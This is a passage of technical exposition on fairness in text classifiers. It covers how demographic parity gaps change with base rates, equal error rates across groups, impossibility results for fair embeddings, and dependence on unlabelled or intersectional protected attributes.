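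Tests of stereotyped associations cannot replace measuring decisions either. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) show in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a model's associations between groups and loaded terms can be independent of how evenly it performs across those groups. FairFil's lower association scores are therefore weak evidence about the decisions of a classifier that uses its embeddings.

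### Changes in the population

Overall independence holds only for the population in which it was established. The classifier in the earlier table that predicted 1 for half of each group had true-positive rates of 100% for group 0 and 62.5% for group 1, and false-positive rates of 37.5% and 0%. If both base rates become 50% and these four rates stay the same, the classifier predicts 1 for 68.75% of group 0 and 31.25% of group 1. The parity gap rises from zero to 37.5 percentage points without any change to the classifier.

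Equality within labels still holds after this kind of change. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups keeps those rates when the base rates change. Its parity gap is 48 points when the groups' base rates are 80% and 20%, and zero when they are equal. This assumes that texts with a given label and attribute stay the same, which is plausible when the label shapes the text but less so when the text shapes the label, because the relation between them can then change.

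Veitch and colleagues trained on reviews where 30% of each sentiment group had the matching label, then raised that share in the test data. Ordinary BERT lost accuracy quickly as the share rose, and on the helpfulness task it did worse than guessing when the share was 80%. The conditional penalty was the most robust to this change when the label was product category, and the marginal penalty was the most robust when the label was helpfulness. Both penalties reduced accuracy somewhat on data like the training data.

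*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no embedding can guarantee demographic parity for every population unless it is the same for every text. Any other embedding differs between some text from group 0 and some text from group 1. If each group wrote only its own text from this pair, a classifier that separates the two embeddings would have a parity gap of 1. Real populations are never this extreme, but a supplier who erases gender on one collection of biographies still cannot guarantee parity on another.

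### Attributes that nobody labelled

Every penalty here needs values of the protected attribute S, or a stand-in such as names. An encoder that hides gender may still reveal religion, disability or class, and neither the penalty nor the attacker can detect this without labels for those attributes. Shen and colleagues warn that a text can reveal several protected attributes even when the dataset has labels for only one.

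Penalizing dependence on each attribute separately can also miss dependence on their combination. Suppose gender and race are independent, each has two equally common values coded 0 and 1, and Z is 1 when the two codes match and 0 otherwise. Z is then independent of each attribute on its own. But a classifier that accepts everyone with Z = 1 accepts everyone in two of the four combined groups and nobody in the other two. A penalty on the four combined groups would detect this, but each group would have fewer texts, so every estimate would have larger errors.
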